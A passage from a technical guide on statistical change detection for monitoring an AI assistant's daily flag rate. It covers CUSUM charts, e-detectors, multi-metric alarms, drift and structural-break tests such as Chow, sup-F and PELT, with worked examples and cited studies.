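| 0.4 points | 10.4 | 44 |
| 0.8 points | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 1.2 points | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.6 points | 2.0 | 1.2 |

CUSUM detects a rise of 0.4 points four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and has fewer false alarms. If the operator raised the Shewhart limit until its false alarms were as rare as CUSUM's, its delay would grow from 44 to about 52 days. Charts that detect falls as well as rises have about the same delays but twice as many false alarms, one every 465 days for CUSUM and one every 370 for the Shewhart chart.

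For rises of three standard deviations or more, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both charts. Running both for the assistant would produce a false alarm roughly every 400 days, which seems acceptable in exchange for catching a sudden collapse on its first day.

The SAS tables also show the effect of changing the threshold. With $h=4$, the mean time to a false alarm is 335 days and the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation rise is 8.4 days. With $h=6$, these become 2,553 and 12.4 days. Each extra unit of threshold makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds only two days of delay. A false alarm can still come well before the mean time. When the mean is 931 days, an unchanged system has about a 9% chance of raising an alarm in the next three months.

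An alarm can also occur when the average hasn't risen. In one of Bourazas's examples, an upward CUSUM with a normal run length of 200 raises an alarm after about 15 readings when the standard deviation doubles and the average stays the same. The assistant's chart could raise an alarm for the same reason if the scorer checks fewer replies.

### How fast any rule can be

Page found his rule by intuition, and proofs of its quality came later. Gary Lorden developed the first theory of the worst case in 1971, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts. Lorden judged a rule by its average delay for the least favourable change date and the least favourable readings before it. Among all rules with an average run length of at least $\gamma$, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

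$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average daily log-likelihood ratio after the change, equal to $\delta^2/2$ for normal readings. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches this bound as false alarms become rarer. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal in Lorden's sense at every false alarm rate, not just in the limit.

These proofs assume independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. If those assumptions hold, an operator who wants faster detection should look for better data instead of a cleverer rule. Scoring 20,000 replies a day would cut the assistant's standard deviation to about 0.27 points, so the same rise of 0.4 points would be 1.5 standard deviations. A CUSUM set for a rise of that size ($k=0.75$, $h=3.75$) detects it in 5.7 days and has a false alarm every 1,376 days. Scoring ten times as many replies would therefore cut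 the delay by a little less than half.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is a close relative that adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible start dates instead of taking the best one. If $L_t$ is today's likelihood ratio, its recursion is $R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})L_t$. It also approaches the bound as false alarms become rarer. Bayesian detection starts from a daily probability $\rho$ that a change occurs and uses each reading to update the odds that one has already happened:

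$$O_t = \frac{O_{t-1} + \rho}{1-\rho}\,L_t.$$

For very small $\rho$ this is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic multiplied by $\rho$. The advantage for an AI operator is that $\rho$ can be higher on days when the company ships a new version, so that weaker evidence is enough for an alarm. The accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, which are hard to guess for changes that a model provider doesn't announce.

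### When the baseline is slightly wrong

All the run lengths above assume that the true average is exactly 2.0%, but the operator only has an estimate. As shown earlier, thirty days of the assistant's record may contain no more information about the average than ten independent days. In that case, the standard error is 0.13 percentage points, or 0.316 standard deviations.

If the estimate is one standard error too low, every later reading looks 0.316 too high, which reduces the effective $k$ from 0.5 to 0.184. Bourazas gives an approximation by David Siegmund for the average run length:

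$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

For $h=5$, this gives 938 days with a correct baseline, close to the exact 931, but only 94 days with the low one. About one baseline in six is at least this much too low. The calculation assumes that the new readings are independent and normal, that the operator knows the standard deviation exactly, and that the sum starts at zero.

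If the baseline is instead one standard error too high, the mean time to a false alarm is about 48 years, but a rise of 0.4 points takes 20 days to detect rather than 10. The mean time to a false alarm across many operators would look excellent because those with very long times dominate the average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even where the average run length increases.

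Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found a substantial effect even with 1,000 past readings. They also showed that a common correction, which adjusts the threshold until the run length is right on average over all possible baselines, makes short run lengths more frequent. They propose resampling the past readings many times, re-estimating the baseline from each resample, and measuring the error in the resulting thresholds. The operator then raises the threshold enough to reach the desired run length with, say, 90% probability.

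They describe the added delay as modest, but for very short baselines it isn't. With a baseline of ten independent days, the assistant's operator would need a threshold of about 10.3 to keep 931 days between false alarms despite a baseline one standard error too low, and the delay would double to 21 days. With a hundred independent days, a threshold of 6 would be enough, and the delay would be 12 days. For a different kind of CUSUM chart, *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) also recommends at least 100 baseline samples if the run length is a hard requirement. Few AI systems stay unchanged for that many independent days, so most operators will have to accept either a slower alarm or a less certain one.

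### Evidence as winnings

CUSUM needs a distribution for the readings, and flag rates are only roughly normal. Newer methods avoid this by treating evidence as money won in a fair game. For example, an operator starts with one dollar and every morning stakes half of the current total on the flag rate being above 2.0%. A win multiplies the total by 1.5, and a loss by 0.5. If nothing has changed, half the readings are above 2.0%, so the bet makes no money on average. The chance that the dollar ever grows to $1,000 is then at most one in a thousand, however long the game lasts and however often the operator looks. If the rate has risen to 2.4%, 84% of the readings are above 2.0% and the money grows exponentially. In the fourteen-day series above, an operator who starts betting on day 5 wins nine of ten bets and turns the dollar into about $19.

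A dollar staked from the first day of monitoring would do badly, because after a hundred quiet days it would typically be worth less than a millionth of a dollar. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adding a fresh dollar every day. The total, $M_t$, follows the same recursion as Shiryaev–Roberts, with the day's payoff in place of the likelihood ratio:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda r_t),$$

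where $\lambda$ is the share staked and $r_t$ is the day's return, here +1 or −1. An e-detector is any such non-negative total which, in an unchanged system, is on average no larger than the number of days played, whatever rule decides when to stop.

Suppose the alarm goes off when the pot reaches $1,000. Fair bets make no money on average, so the average pot at the alarm can't exceed the average amount paid in. One dollar is paid in each day, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 days. This holds for any number of baseline readings and any shape of distribution, as long as the bet is fair.

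The simple bet on the assistant needs between three and four weeks to detect a rise to 2.4%, while CUSUM needs ten days, because the bet ignores how far above 2.0% each reading is. Better bets use more of the information in each reading, and a bet whose payoff is the likelihood ratio reproduces the classical procedures.

Shin and colleagues applied their method to the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the score difference in every regular-season game from 2010 to 2018. They looked for a rise in the average difference from −1 or lower to above +1, and assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

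### Betting on text and images

A flag rate reveals only the changes that the scorer is designed to detect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the betting approach to raw text and images, where the operator doesn't know in advance what will change.

Their monitor picks a possible date for the change and trains a classifier to distinguish items from before and after it. It then bets that the next item will look like the later ones. The bet's return is the classifier's score for the new item minus its average score on a calibration set of 30 fixed items from before monitoring began. The monitor may revise the date and the classifier after every item. The bet stays approximately fair because the monitor chooses the classifier before the item arrives and never trains it on the calibration set.

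They compared four versions. The first classifies embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or image. The second uses simpler features extracted from the embeddings. The third uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose yes-or-no questions about what has changed, and the fourth averages the pots of the embedding and question versions. They tested these against fixed monitors that measured, for example, the distance of each item from the centre of the calibration set.

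| Data | Change | Fastest version |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Questions from the language model |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Average of two versions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Average of two versions |
| Clinical notes drafted by AI | Vendor updates the model | Average of two versions and embeddings alone |

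The adaptive versions generally beat the fixed monitors at the same false alarm setting. The main exception was the yellow bills, where a fixed monitor set up in advance to look for the right change roughly matched the embedding version. On the restaurant reviews, a fixed monitor given a description of the true change was slow, apparently because a sentence about ambiance poorly indicates how the embeddings of real reviews differ.

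The clinical notes came from the rheumatology department of the University of California, San Francisco, where the vendor updated its note-writing model on February 25, 2026 and disclosed little beyond the date. The data included 300 records of how doctors edited the AI's drafts in the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. The language model's questions about unneeded content applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after, which agreed with what the doctors reported. The hospital's AI team found these questions more useful than an alarm from embeddings, although the embeddings were faster. One run on the notes had a median cost of $13.59 in model fees, so an operator could afford to run it routinely.

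The false alarm guarantee is weaker than the one for an ideal bet because it holds only as the calibration set grows. In simulations without a change, the average run length fell short of its target only with ten calibration items and a target of 10,000, and 30 items were enough. But this is an average over many calibration sets, the kind that Gandy and Kvaløy criticise. Zhou and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of false alarm times at a threshold of 300, and with 30 items it resembled that of an ideal detector. A more serious limitation is that the researchers drew the items at random from before and after the change, so the streams had none of the day-to-day dependence of real traffic. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same throughout.

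### Autocorrelation

Autocorrelation causes extra false alarms because one bad week can look like several independent pieces of evidence. In an example from Bourazas with $k=0.5$ and a threshold of 3.5, there is a false alarm every 200 readings if the readings are independent, but every 38 if neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5. The 931-day figure for the assistant is therefore probably several times too high.

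Dependence between readings is a problem for betting too. Shin and colleagues don't require independent readings, but the bet must be fair given everything that has happened so far. If a high reading on Monday makes a high reading on Tuesday more likely, an even-odds bet on Tuesday's reading isn't fair, and the pot can grow without a regime change.

The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are roughly independent as long as the prediction model is right. This restores the false alarm rate but slows detection, because the predictions soon adapt to the new level. With a correlation of 0.5 between successive readings, a lasting rise of one standard deviation shifts the errors by only about 0.58 of their own standard deviation, and detection takes three to four weeks instead of ten days. An operator can also keep the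 plain CUSUM and choose its threshold by running it on artificial histories built from random one- to two-week blocks of the old record.

Individual conversations also depend on each other. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools feed results back into later prompts. It therefore proposes watching for changes in how a score behaves given the history, not just in its overall distribution. The paper reports no experiments, so how well this works on real conversations is an open question. It lists recalibration, human review and suspending a single feature among the possible responses to an alarm, and adds that the operator may also have to suspend old accuracy guarantees.

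### Many metrics at once

Because a combined score can hide a change, an operator may watch refusals, flags, complaints and task success separately, perhaps for each language and customer group. But if fifty independent charts each produce a false alarm every 931 days on average, together they produce one about every 19 days.

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold on every chart. Getting back to one false alarm in 931 days overall requires a threshold of about 8.9 on each of the fifty charts, which raises the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation rise from 10 to 18 days. The delay less than doubles because, again, it grows only with the logarithm of the run length.

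Operators of hundreds of charts may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that keeping this rate low on a monitor that never stops requires raising thresholds over time, so a change that comes late can take very long to detect. A newer criterion, called error over patience, measures errors relative to how long the monitor has been running. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) controls it by running one e-detector for each metric and applying a multiple-testing rule to the detectors' values.

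E-detectors can also be combined more simply, because the average of several e-detectors is itself an e-detector. The operator can average the fifty pots and raise the alarm when the average reaches 1,000, and the guarantee holds even if the metrics are strongly correlated. If only one metric changes, its pot has to reach 50,000 by itself, but the alarm comes sooner if a faulty update moves twenty of them. To find which metrics changed, the operator has to look at the individual pots.

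### Slow drift

CUSUM also detects gradual changes, though with more delay. The manual *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) reproduces run lengths that F. F. Gan calculated in 1992 for a chart set to catch small shifts ($k=0.25$, $h=8$). If the average rises by 0.05 standard deviations per reading, the alarm comes after about 21 readings. For the assistant, this means the flag rate rises by 0.02 points a day and is up about 0.4 points when the alarm comes. A drift of 0.01 standard deviations per reading takes 52 readings to detect, and a drift of 0.001 takes 187. An unchanged system would raise a false alarm after about 737 readings.

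These figures hold only if the baseline stays fixed. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes fixed limits, set from an initial period, and adaptive limits, set from a moving window of recent readings. It recommends adaptive limits for systems that drift naturally. Adaptive limits avoid repeated alarms about harmless drift, but they also hide harmful drift of the same speed. If the assistant's operator set a limit three standard deviations from the average of the last four weeks, a drift of 0.02 points a day would go unnoticed for nearly three months on average, and by then the flag rate would have almost doubled.

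An operator who needs adaptive limits for daily work can also run a second chart that compares new data with the original baseline, using a small $k$ and a high threshold. If only the second chart raises an alarm, the likely cause is a drift that the moving average has absorbed.

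## Testing and dating a break in the record

Suppose the assistant's CUSUM chart has raised an alarm, and the operator waits ten more days before looking back at the record, which now covers sixty days. The first forty days average 2.0% and the last twenty average 2.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points within each period. The operator needs to know whether chance could produce this difference and, if not, on which day the rate rose. Econometricians have studied both questions since at least 1960. They call a date at which the parameters of a statistical model change a structural break.

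### A date known in advance

Gregory Chow's test of 1960 is for a break whose possible date the operator already knows. The operator fits one model to the whole record, fits separate models before and after the date, and compares the squared errors:

$$F = \frac{(S_0 - S_1 - S_2)/k}{(S_1 + S_2)/(n-2k)}$$

$S_0$ is the sum of squared distances between the readings and the single model. $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the same sums for the two separate models, $n$ is the number of readings, and $k$ is the number of parameters in each model. For the flag rate the model is just an average, so $k=1$. Splitting the record after day 40 reduces the sum of squares from 11.41 to 9.28, so

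$$F = \frac{11.41-9.28}{9.28/58} = \frac{2.13}{0.16} \approx 13.3.$$

If nothing has changed and the readings are independent and normal, $F$ exceeds 4.0 only 5% of the time. The rise passes easily.

The date tested for a break has to come from somewhere other than the readings. *Testing, Monitoring, and Dating Structural Changes in the UK Seatbelt Data* uses monthly counts of British car drivers killed or seriously injured from 1969 to 1984. Seatbelts became compulsory on January 31, 1983, so an analyst can test that date without having picked it from the casualty figures. The assistant's operator can do the same if the company shipped a new model after day 40 and the operator chose that date before plotting the readings.

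A date read off the CUSUM chart doesn't qualify. That date is when the chart last stood at zero, just before a run of high readings, so splitting the record there almost guarantees a large $F$. In a sixty-day record with no change, the largest $F$ from any split in the middle 70% of the record exceeds 4.0 roughly one time in four.

### Searching for the date

The valid alternative is to compute $F$ at every admissible date and compare the largest value with a threshold that accounts for searching many dates. The survey *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces the idea to Richard Quandt in 1960 and its general treatment to Donald Andrews in 1993. Dates near either end give unstable estimates, so the usual search excludes the first and last 15% of the record. For a sixty-day record, that leaves splits between day 9 and day 51.

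Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives these thresholds for a single parameter:

| Dates searched | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The midpoint only | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| The middle 70% | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| The middle 90% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

Searching for the break date more than doubles the 5% threshold, but the assistant's statistic of 13.3 still exceeds even the 1% threshold. Anyone copying thresholds should use the 2003 table, because the values for eight parameters in the 1993 original were too small. With those values, a test at the nominal 5% level rejected 8.4% of the time when there was no break.

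Each extra parameter that is allowed to change raises the threshold for detecting a break. If the operator lets all seven weekday averages change separately, the threshold for the Wald form of the statistic (here, seven times $F$) is 22.06. An equal rise on every day of the week would probably not push the statistic past that threshold. Testing the average alone seems better unless there is a reason to suspect that the weekly pattern has changed.

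These thresholds hold for long records. In the lecture notes *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tests a model for forecasting US economic growth that has seven coefficients and about fifty years of quarterly data. The test statistic is 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72 (p = 0.008). Hansen then simulates many artificial records with no break, keeping the explanatory variables fixed, and finds a statistic that large in 10.6% of them, so the evidence for a break is much weaker than it first appeared. An operator with sixty readings should simulate too, especially if the model has more than one or two parameters.

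The same search can find a change in spread. Hansen applies it to the squared residuals of the growth model and gets a statistic of 15.96, well above the threshold of 12.16, for a fall in variance from 14.8 to 4.9 in the second half of 1983. Simulation confirms this result. For the assistant, this version would detect a cut in the daily sample that did not change the average. If the average and the spread may both have changed, the operator should estimate the spread separately on each side of the date, because Chow's formula assumes that both sides have the same spread.

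### What autocorrelation does to the result

So far the readings have been independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring days, sixty days are worth only about twenty. The corrected statistic is a third of the original:

$$\frac{13.3}{3} \approx 4.4.$$

That barely passes the test for a date known in advance and fails the test for one found by searching the record. Twenty days at 2.4% may therefore be convincing evidence against a release the operator singled out beforehand, but weak evidence of a break at some unspecified time.

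The correction can be too large, because a shift in the average makes readings on the same side of it resemble each other, which looks like autocorrelation. *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) finds that a classical test for autocorrelation gives too many false positives for this reason, even when the noise is independent. In the assistant's record, the rise alone creates a correlation of about 0.17 between neighbouring days, and this correlation fades very slowly at longer lags. If an operator ignores the break when estimating correlations and corrects for those up to two weeks apart, $F$ will fall from 13.3 to about 4, even if the noise is independent.

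A bigger break doesn't help, because it also creates more apparent autocorrelation. With that correction, the statistic for this record could not exceed about 5.6, whether the rate rose to 2.4% or to 24%. Casini and Perron describe simulations in which the power of one such test fell towards zero as the break grew, and advise against tests of this type. The operator should subtract each period's average from its data before measuring the autocorrelation, or measure it in an older record with no known changes.

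### Adding up the residuals

Another family of tests adds up residuals, the differences between the readings and the predictions of a model that assumes no break. Brown, Durbin and Evans published the first widely used version in 1975. It predicts each reading from the earlier ones, adds up the prediction errors, and signals a break if the sum crosses either of two straight lines that move apart over time. Economists call it a CUSUM test, but unlike the live alarm of the same name, it never resets its sum to zero.

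For the assistant, the errors after day 40 start large but shrink as the new readings enter the average used for prediction. By day 60 the sum would typically reach about 15 standard deviations, below the 5% line of about 22, so the test misses the break.

Ploberger and Krämer proposed in 1992 to use the differences from the average of the whole record instead. Berkes, Horváth and colleagues (2006), in *On discriminating between long-range dependence and changes in mean*, give the statistic as

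$$T = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{n}}\max_{j}\left|\sum_{t=1}^{j}(x_t-\bar{x})\right|,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the overall average and $s$ is the standard deviation, corrected for any autocorrelation. The assistant's first forty readings average 0.133 points below the overall 2.133%, so the sum reaches −5.33 on day 40. With $s = 0.44$, $T$ is about 1.57. It passes at the 5% level, where the threshold is 1.36, and narrowly fails at the 1% level, where it is 1.63.

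The sup-F test rejected more firmly because it gives more weight than the sum does to breaks away from the middle of the record. If both statistics use the same estimate of the noise, the squared sum at a date equals $F$ times $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the record before that date. The factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.09 when a tenth of the record remains.

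A plot of the running sum helps distinguish a level shift from a drift or an outlier. A level shift produces two roughly straight lines that meet at the change point, a steady drift produces a smooth curve, and an outlier produces a single jump.

### Several breaks

Operators repair faults, so a record often contains a rise followed by a fall. For example, Claude Code had six change points within 47 days. Tests for a single break do badly on such records because the periods before the fault and after the repair bring the averages on either side of any split closer together.

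Suppose the assistant's rate is 2.0% for thirty days, then 2.4% for thirty, then 2.0% again for thirty. The best single split gives an $F$ of 4.3, far below 8.68. Allowing two breaks gives an $F$ of 10.0.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for this case in 1998. For each possible number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total squared error. Trying every combination of dates would take too long with more than a few breaks, but a record of $n$ readings has only $n(n+1)/2$ possible segments. Their program computes the error of each segment once and builds the best combination from those results.

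To choose the number of breaks, Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with each number up to a limit such as five and takes the largest statistic. In the ninety-day example, the largest is 10.0, above the 5% threshold of about 8.9, so the test finds at least one break. The operator can then test whether one more break improves the fit, then another, until the improvement isn't significant. Starting that sequence from zero breaks is risky because it can stop too early, as it would in the example, where the first break looks too weak on its own.

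The method also requires a minimum length for each regime. The usual minimum is 15% of the record, or about two weeks in a ninety-day record. Anthropic's length limits on Claude Code were in force for four days, so this method would have missed them however large their effect.

### Penalised segmentation

Computer scientists and statisticians more often choose the number of breaks with a penalty. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) present the best-known algorithm, PELT (pruned exact linear time), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. It minimises

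$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } i) + \beta m,$$

where $m$ is the number of change points, $C$ measures how badly a segment fits and $\beta$ is the penalty for each change point. Without a penalty, the best fit would put every reading in a segment of its own.

For the flag rate, a suitable $C$ is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, divided by the noise variance of 0.16. In the sixty-day record, a break after day 40 lowers the total $C$ by 13.3, so PELT keeps the break if the penalty $\beta$, which acts as a critical value, is smaller than that.

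Killick and colleagues describe two common penalties. Akaike's criterion adds 2 for each parameter that a break introduces, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds $\log n$, which is 4.1 for sixty readings. If the operator counts only the new average as a parameter, BIC gives about the same threshold as a Chow test at a known date, and PELT will find breaks in at least a quarter of unchanged records. Counting the date as a second parameter raises the BIC penalty to 8.2, close to the sup-F threshold. Neither penalty allows for autocorrelation. If sixty daily readings carry only as much information as twenty independent ones, the 8.2 should be roughly tripled to 25, and PELT would then report no break.

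The algorithm works through the record from the beginning. Let $G(s)$ be the lowest penalised cost for the first $s$ readings, with $G(0)=-\beta$. Then

$$G(s)=\min_{t<s}\left[G(t)+C(t+1,\dots,s)+\beta\right],$$

where $t$ is the last reading before the most recent break. PELT speeds this up by discarding some values of $t$. If $G(t)+C(t+1,\dots,s)$ is at least $G(s)$, then placing the latest break at $s$ will always be at least as good as placing it at $t$, however the record continues. The computing time grows in proportion to the length of the record if breaks keep occurring at a steady rate, and up to its square otherwise. None of this matters for sixty readings. It could matter for an operator with years of hourly data on hundreds of metrics.

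Binary segmentation, an older method, looks for the best single break, splits the record there and repeats the search in each part. It finds neither break in the ninety-day fault-and-repair record. With two parameters per break, the BIC penalty is 9.0 for each, and the best single break improves the fit by only 5.0, so the search stops immediately. Two breaks together improve the fit by 20, which exceeds their combined penalty of 18, so PELT finds both. Killick and colleagues found a similar difference between the methods when they looked for changes between calm and stormy periods in hourly North Atlantic wave heights from 2005 to 2012. PELT found 17 change points, while binary segmentation found 6, with none between 2008 and 2012.

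PELT minimises the penalised cost exactly, but the quality of the result depends on the choice of cost function and penalty. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension that computes the result for a range of penalties, which is probably the safest way to use PELT. A break that appears at every penalty from 5 to 25 deserves more attention than one that appears only below 6.

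### How precisely a break can be dated

The natural estimate of the date is the split with the smallest squared error. Its uncertainty can be surprisingly large. Hansen gives a confidence interval due to Bai, which for a change in average is

$$\hat{T} \pm c\,\frac{\omega^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\hat{T}$ is the estimated date, $\delta$ is the size of the shift, and $\omega^2$ is the noise variance, adjusted for correlation between days. If sixty days of data carry only as much information as twenty independent days, the adjustment multiplies the variance by three. The constant $c$ is 4.7 for 80% confidence, 7.7 for 90% and 11.0 for 95%.

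| Lasting rise in the flag rate | 95% interval, independent readings | 95% interval, thirty days worth ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | ±11 days | ±33 days |
| 0.8 points | ±3 days | ±8 days |
| 1.2 points | ±1 day | ±4 days |

Only readings close to the break help to date it. The length of the record doesn't appear in the formula, so another year of quiet data would improve the two averages but leave the interval about as wide. Scoring more replies narrows it. If the operator has kept the replies and can score 20,000 a day for the weeks around the suspected date, the interval for a rise of 0.4 points shrinks from ±11 to about ±5 days. Using several metrics also helps, as Casini and Perron note. Four independent metrics that each shifted by one standard deviation on the same day would give about ±3 days.

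Bai's intervals are too narrow when the break is small, which is when an operator most wants to rely on them. In 2007, Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller proposed testing every possible date and keeping those the test can't reject. The resulting set contains the true date more reliably but may include nearly every date in the record. For the 1983 fall in the variance of US growth, Bai's 90% interval runs from the second quarter of 1983 to the fourth, while Elliott and Müller's runs from late 1980 to late 1993. Hansen suggests calculating both. When they differ this much, it seems wise to treat the narrow one as a best guess.

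### Matching the date to a release log

With an interval of ±11 days, the window is 23 days wide. A company that ships every week will find three releases in it, and someone will be able to explain how one of them raised the flag rate, so a match is almost no evidence that the release was the cause. If the company changes the system only about once every three months, a random 23-day window contains a change about 25% of the time, so a match is stronger evidence.

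To avoid fitting an explanation after the fact, the operator should fix the interval before opening the log, then list everything inside it. The list should include model releases and changes to the scorer, the sampling and the standing instructions, as well as dates when no change was planned but a provider might have made one.

Starting from the log is better still. If the company made three changes during the sixty days, the operator can run a Chow test at each of the three dates and divide the 5% risk of a false alarm among them. The threshold for $F$ is then about 6.1, well below the 8.68 for a full search. The uncorrected $F$ of 13.3 exceeds it. Allowing for autocorrelation reduces $F$ to 4.4, which would exceed the threshold if the log listed only one date but doesn't with three.

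Climate scientists have a similar problem, because moving a weather station or replacing its thermometer also shifts the readings. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, report that a typical US station undergoes about six such changes per century. They also cite work that uses station records to assign some dates a higher prior probability of a break. A release log could serve the same purpose for an AI system, if someone sets the probabilities before looking at the monitoring data.

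Knowing the exact date of a break may not be enough to identify its cause, because two changes can happen on the same day. Anthropic, for example, shortened Claude Code's replies on the day it released Opus 4.7. Besides matching the date, a proposed cause should have a consequence that the operator hasn't yet checked. If a release caused a rise in a monitored metric, customers who received the release a week later should show the rise a week later.

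### The newest readings

Retrospective tests are weakest at the end of the record, where a monitor needs them most. Suppose the rate rose to 2.4% ten days ago, after fifty days at 2.0%. This is about when the live chart raises its alarm. The expected difference gives

$$F = \frac{50\times10}{60}\times\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2} \approx 8.3,$$

just short of 8.68. For an 80% chance of passing, the operator needs about twenty days after the break, even with independent readings. A rise five days ago gives an $F$ of 4.6, and the usual 15% trimming excludes its date from the search anyway.

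A test on the readings that caused an alarm also can't distinguish a true alarm from a false one. The assistant's chart reaches its threshold of 5 in ten days only if those days average at least one standard deviation above the baseline, so $F$ comes out at about 8 whether or not the underlying rate has changed.

Fresh readings can confirm a break. In the sixty-day example, the last ten days came after the alarm. If they also average 2.4%, the operator can compare them with the first forty days without searching for a break date, and $F$ is about 8, against a threshold of about 4. If thirty days of readings carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the operator would have to wait about sixteen days after the alarm, rather than ten, for $F$ to reach the threshold.

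When there isn't time to wait for more readings, *End-of-Sample Instability Tests* (Andrews, 2003) offers a test for changes that affect only the last few readings, or even just one. Chow's test for this case requires independent, normal errors. Andrews's method, as Hansen describes it, compares the final stretch with every earlier stretch of the same length. To test the last five days, the assistant's operator could measure how far the average reading for those days is from the baseline, then do the same for all 56 five-day stretches in the preceding sixty days. If only one of the 56 is at least as far from the baseline, the p-value is about 0.02.

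Comparing a five-day stretch with earlier ones accounts for ordinary autocorrelation without a separate correction, because the earlier stretches contain it too. But the 56 earlier stretches overlap heavily, so one bad week in the old record can raise the p-value a lot. The operator also has to choose the five-day length before seeing which length gives the most alarming result.

### Trends that look like steps

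Every test described so far compares a constant average with one or more sudden shifts. If the rate drifts gradually instead, the tests still find breaks. Suppose the flag rate rises by 0.02 points a day throughout the sixty days. The average of the second half is then 0.6 points above that of the first, $F$ is about 28, and the best date falls in the middle, even though the rate rose no faster then than on any other day.

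Shi and colleagues show how misleading it can be to ignore trends when looking for breaks, using the annual temperature of central England from 1659 to 2020. With a model that allows only changes in the average, they find seven breaks. The averages of the last few periods rise in steps, and two of the breaks fall around the cold year of 1740, which looks more like an outlier. With a model that allows a trend within each period, they find three breaks, in 1700, 1739 and 1988, with faster warming after 1988.

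They then simulated 500 series with a steady trend as strong as the one in the temperatures since 1772. BIC correctly selected a trend model for only 18% of them and selected a step model for the rest. So a good score for a step model is poor evidence against drift when the drift is slow compared with the noise. An operator should fit both a step model and a trend model, and check whether the rate keeps rising within each supposed regime. If it does, it is not useful to search the release log for the dates of the steps.

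### Persistence that looks like a break, and the reverse

Some series stay above or below their average for long periods without any change in the process behind them. These series have long memory, which means that even readings many days apart remain correlated, whereas ordinary autocorrelation fades quickly. *Estimation of the long-run variance of nonlinear time series* (2024) explains that Benoit Mandelbrot called the resulting false shifts the Joseph effect, after the biblical years of plenty and famine.

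Berkes and colleagues write that many tests for change points reject the null hypothesis when a series has long memory, and most tests for long memory reject it when the series has change points. They prove that the cumulative statistic $T$ grows without limit in either case, so more data makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

One solution is to split the record at the estimated break and calculate $T$ separately for each part. If a single break was responsible, both parts should look stable, which in a 5% test means that both values of $T$ are below about 1.48. If the series has long memory, each part should appear to contain further breaks. The theory concerns long records, and sixty daily readings are probably far too few to distinguish a single break from long memory. Years of daily data might be enough, but few AI systems stay the same for that long.

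A related dispute in economics began with Perron in 1989. Economists had concluded that shocks to national output and many other series never fade, because standard tests couldn't reject that possibility. Perron showed that a single break, at the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, could produce the same test result in a series that otherwise returns to a stable trend. Allowing for those breaks, Perron rejected permanent shocks in 11 of 14 American series. Critics objected that Perron had picked the two dates already knowing the history. In 1992, Eric Zivot and Donald Andrews searched the data for the break date instead and adjusted the test's thresholds to account for the search. The evidence against permanent shocks became weaker for many of the series, though stronger for a few. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) counts tests that distinguish permanent shocks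 from broken trends among the three major innovations of the preceding fifteen years.

If the assistant's rate has moved to a new level, the old baseline is wrong. If it is wandering slowly around 2.0%, the baseline average is right and the alarm limits are too narrow. The readings alone often aren't enough to tell which is happening, so an operator should look for evidence from outside the series, such as a logged change or a shift in the answers to a fixed set of questions.

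### From one look back to continuing surveillance

An operator who reruns the sup-F test every morning will eventually find a break that doesn't exist, as happens with any significance test repeated indefinitely. Chu, White and Stinchcombe point this out in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996) and propose two ways to extend retrospective tests to data that are still arriving.

Both methods start from a historical record that the analyst has judged stable. As new readings arrive, the first method adds up the prediction errors, and the second compares updated estimates of the model's parameters with the historical ones. Each raises an alarm when its result crosses a boundary. The boundary grows fast enough that an unchanged system has a small chance, such as 5%, of ever crossing it.

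For example, the operator could take forty stable days, predict each new reading from the average of all earlier ones, and add up the errors in standard deviations from the start of the record. A boundary for the sum after $n$ readings in all, counting the first forty, is

$$\sqrt{n\left(7.78+\ln\frac{n}{40}\right)}.$$

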